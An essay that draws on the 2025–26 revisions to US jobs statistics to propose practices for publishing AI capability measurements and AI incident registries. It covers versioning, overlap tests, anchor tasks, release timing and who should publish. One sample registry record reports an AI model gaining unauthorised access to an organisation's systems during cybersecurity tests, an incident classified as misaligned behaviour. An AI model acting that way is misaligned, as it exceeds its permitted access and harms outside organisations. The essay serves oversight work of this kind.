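### The US jobs figures in 2025 and 2026

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) cut its estimate of job growth in May from 144,000 to 19,000 and in June from 147,000 to 14,000. The agency called these revisions larger than normal and attributed monthly revisions to late reports and recalculated seasonal adjustments (*The Employment Situation*, 2025). President Trump dismissed the agency's head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the numbers "rigged" (Economic Policy Institute, *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*). Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that there was still no evidence of manipulation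 a year later.

The preliminary benchmark revision came out on 9 September, the date announced in the August release. It lowered the March 2025 job count by 911,000, or 0.6 percent. The Secretary of Labor said it gave Americans "even more reason to doubt the integrity" of the data, in the Department of Labor's *Secretary Chavez-DeRemer statement on BLS preliminary benchmark revision*. The final revision, published in February 2026, was a reduction of 862,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) puts this at 0.5 percent of all jobs, while no benchmark revision in the previous ten years had exceeded 0.3 percent.

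A revision of half a percent to an indicator's level can remove most of its reported growth. Reuters reported that the February release cut job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

The revision history helps readers judge the monthly jobs figures more fairly. For ten months of 2025, the BLS published both a first and a third estimate, and the average change between them was 57,000 jobs, close to the long-run average. But all ten changes were downward, which looks like bias to anyone who doesn't know that eleven of the twelve changes in 2021 were upward.

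Archived vintages also let researchers test whether the data had become less reliable. The Cleveland Fed used the Philadelphia and St. Louis archives to examine benchmark revisions since 1980 and found no sign of a lasting change in their pattern. The latest revision was just outside the range that the BLS treats as normal. Past benchmark revisions also helped predict later ones, so users could have partly corrected for them. The next preliminary benchmark revision, in August 2026, was only 79,000 jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026).

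Because of a 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, there will never be an unemployment rate for that October. The rate comes from interviews with households about a particular week, which the BLS could not conduct retrospectively. Firms keep payroll records, so the BLS could collect October's job numbers afterwards, and it published them on 16 December, after the Fed's last meeting of the year (Bloomberg's *BLS Cancels October Jobs Report After Missed Data in Shutdown* (2025)). Some people suspected a motive. McEntarfer, by then a private citizen, replied "No conspiracy here, folks" (Wiseman, *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report due to 43-day shutdown*).

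The revisions were therefore statistically sound, but officials still used them to attack the agency. The dismissal also did damage, since Mutikani reports that private economists began to worry about the data after it. Good revision practice did not protect the BLS from the attacks or the dismissal, but it let outsiders check the accusations, which they could not have done if the agency had quietly replaced its old figures.

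### Showing the range

The August release called July's gain of 73,000 jobs "little changed", because a monthly change has to reach about 136,000 to be statistically significant. Few readers would have known that the same margin applied to the earlier figures. For the June estimate of 147,000, it gives a range of 11,000 to 283,000, which includes the revised value of 14,000. The range for May also includes its revised value. If the headlines in early July had given the range, the August revision would have been less of a shock.

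The Bank of England has drawn such ranges since 1996. Its fan charts surround a forecast with shaded bands, each with a stated probability of containing the outcome, and the bands are wider for dates further in the future. The GDP chart has also had a fan over past quarters, because the Bank expects statisticians to revise those figures. Fan charts discourage readers from treating one number as exact, and they are easy to check afterwards, since outcomes should fall inside the bands about as often as the Bank said they would.

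There is less evidence that fan charts change how people read a forecast. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended dropping them, partly because the public paid them little attention. A publisher of AI risk indicators should probably put the range in the headline sentence as well as in a chart, because "between 3 and 12 hours, most likely 5" is harder to overlook than shading.

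### A capability series that survives new tests

The specification below adapts these practices to AI. It is an inference from the economic record and METR's experience, and neither economists nor METR has proposed it as a whole.

Every value needs a version number that distinguishes a corrected mistake from a change of method. METR's labels TH1 and TH1.1 already mark a change of tasks, and a third digit could mark corrections like the one made in March 2026. Old values should stay online beside the new ones, as METR does with its data for both versions.

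When the tasks change, the publisher should run the same models on the old and new tasks for an overlap period and, where it can, change one thing at a time. METR tested o3 on the old tasks with its old and new software, and the horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78. On the new tasks, with the new software, it was 121 minutes. The published rise of 29% therefore combines a fall of 17%, some of it chance variation between runs, with a rise of 55% from the new tasks. Without the test of the new software on the old tasks, users would have underestimated the effect of the new tasks.

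The overlap also makes it possible to convert old values that nobody can re-measure. The simplest method multiplies them all by the average ratio of new to old values, which is 0.96 for the seven models with both. But the revision lowered short horizons and raised long ones, so a line fitted to the logarithms does better:

new horizon = 0.35 × (old horizon)^1.26

with both horizons in minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an old horizon of 173 minutes and no new one in METR's January table. The average ratio converts this to 167 minutes and the line to about 230. The line's typical error is a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.6 for the ratio, so the true conversion could easily be 170 or 310 minutes. A publisher should mark such values as converted, and should not apply the line to models far weaker or stronger than the seven.

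METR did not re-estimate the three earliest models in its trend since 2019, so the trend in effect treats their estimates as unchanged (a ratio of 1). But the estimates for the two weakest models that METR did re-estimate fell sharply.

A set of anchor tasks that stay the same in every version provides a second link. METR left 102 tasks unchanged in January, and it could report each model's success rate on them separately. If a model's horizon changes but its anchor score doesn't, the new tasks caused the change. Anchors become less useful as models learn to pass them all or developers train on them, so the set should cover a wide range of task lengths, and the publisher should replace only some of the anchors at a time.

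Evaluators cannot re-test a model they can no longer run. Of the 19 models that METR did not re-estimate in January, some were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Once a model is retired, nobody can go back and collect a missing reading, as with the October unemployment rate. METR obtained readings for two models by running them on the new tasks with its old software before their developer withdrew them. Developers should give evaluators several months' notice before retiring a model, and preferably keep a copy that a named evaluator can still run.

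The record for one model could have looked like this at the end of January 2026. The values are METR's, and the layout is a proposal.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Series and version | 50% time horizon, TH1.1 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Reference date | 24 November 2025 (public release) |
| Vintage | January 2026 |
| Value and 95% range | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| Previous value | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268), TH1, still online |
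| Reason for revision | Change of method: new tasks and new test software |
| Overlap result | 270 minutes on the old tasks with the new software |
| Tasks | 228, of which 102 unchanged since TH1 |
| Known weakness | Measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more |
| Access for retesting | Public; no agreement for after retirement |
| Next scheduled revision | No date set; METR expects further changes |

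Two of these entries are gaps. Publishing them as gaps is useful because it lets planners know that the series could change at any time and that this model may drop out of it.

### An incident series that keeps its history

An incident record needs separate fields for the four dates from occurrence to publication, and a status such as alleged, confirmed, disputed, merged with another record or withdrawn. The registry should never delete a record. If it merges five duplicates, users should be able to see which five and check that they were duplicates.

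An incident registry should log each change of category with its date and reason. If it changes its definitions, it should classify at least a year of old incidents under both the old and the new ones, which serves the same purpose as an overlap period for tests. It should publish every count with a measure of exposure, or at least state that none exists.

The next record uses one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. The identifier is invented.

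| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 2026-0412 |
| Event | Claude Opus 4.7 gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test |
| Counted as | One incident (four test runs, one organisation) |
| Occurred | Between April and July 2026; exact dates not published |
| Detected | 24 July 2026 |
| Victim told | 27 July 2026 or not yet (Anthropic reached two of three victims) |
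| Made public | 30 July 2026 |
| Status | Confirmed by the developer |
| Cause | Misaligned behaviour |
| Reclassifications | July: closer to operational failure. September: misaligned behaviour, after further study of the models' reasoning |
| How it came to light | Search of stored records after another company's disclosure |
| Exposure | 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet |
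| Severity | Not scored; no common scale |

The registry should also have an annual benchmark. The BLS can compare its survey with tax records that cover nearly every job, and no such count of AI incidents exists. But two incomplete lists can still give an estimate of the total if their compilers work independently. Suppose the registry has 60 incidents for a year, insurers have 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The registry then caught half of the insurers' incidents. If it also caught half of all incidents, the total is 120:

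total = 60 × 40 / 20

The estimate is too low if both lists favour the same incidents, for example because insurers and registry editors read the same newspapers. It also omits any kind of incident that neither group could find.

A benchmark of this sort may not show when the missing incidents occurred. The BLS has the same problem with its March benchmark, and it spreads the difference evenly over the preceding year. A revision of 862,000 jobs thus lowered estimated monthly job growth by about 72,000. An AI registry that finds missing incidents by searching old records can instead enter each one under the date it occurred.

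### How soon to publish

AI capability changes faster than employment, so a delayed AI indicator goes out of date sooner. If the best time horizon doubles every 110 days, it grows by about 46% in the 60 days between the first and third jobs estimates. A publisher that waited 60 days to remove a 20% error would have a more accurate number, but better models may already have overtaken the one it measured.

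Publishers could give a first value within two or three weeks of a model's release, labelled "preliminary" and with a wide uncertainty range. This would suit most users, and those who want more accuracy can wait for the next value. Publishers could make routine revisions each quarter and change the tasks once a year, with several months' notice. They should correct mistakes that could affect a safety decision without waiting for the next scheduled revision.

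Preliminary figures published early will sometimes be badly wrong, as happened at the BLS in 2025. A publisher can limit the damage by building up a revision history before anything depends on the series. Readers can then compare the first large revision with earlier ones, and the publisher doesn't have to introduce the idea of revision during a dispute.

### Who should publish

An independent evaluator such as METR can test models soon after release and has corrected its own mistakes openly. But it needs developers' consent to access their models, and it has no obligation to publish by any set date. A government safety institute is more likely to be given confidential results. The UK's AI Security Institute also built the test software that METR now uses. However, it is part of a government that sets AI policy, and ministers may prefer certain results.

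Statistical offices have the most experience with release calendars, confidential business data and revisions, but they have little with AI, and their independence is not guaranteed. By the start of 2026, more than a third of senior posts at the BLS were vacant by one estimate, and Mutikani reports that the administration had also disbanded boards of outside experts who advised on the data. Brett Matsumoto, whom the Senate confirmed as BLS commissioner in August 2026, promised that career staff would approve any change of method and that the agency would announce it in advance, with the research behind it. Publishers of AI indicators could adopt the same rule unchanged.

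Incident counts and capability tests probably need different publishers. Counting incidents resembles counting workplace injuries, which the BLS already does from employers' reports, so a statistical office could run the incident registry. Capability tests need specialists, and at least two organisations should run them so that they can check each other's results. An institution other than the publisher should hold the archive. The Philadelphia and St. Louis Feds keep their own copies of the jobs data, so nobody who took control of the BLS could rewrite what it had published.

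### What to keep secret, and for how long

Some secrecy is necessary to protect test tasks and the victims of incidents, but it makes outside checks harder. The Fed releases its staff forecasts after five years, but most other central banks did not regularly release theirs when Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy wrote *Monetary Policy Evaluation in Real Time* (2008). To evaluate their policies, he had to build models that imitated the Fed's forecasts, then use them to guess what the Bank of England, the Bank of Canada and the German Bundesbank might have expected.

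A fixed delay is still much better than permanent secrecy, because it lets researchers check old decisions. For AI the delay could be far shorter than five years, which is more than 16 doublings at the current pace. Information about how a company trained its models a year ago should be much less useful to competitors than it was at the time. A developer that redacts evidence from an outside assessment could deposit the full version with the archive on the same day and agree to its release after 12 months, except for details that would help someone carry out an attack. The deposit would prevent the company from changing the evidence before its release.
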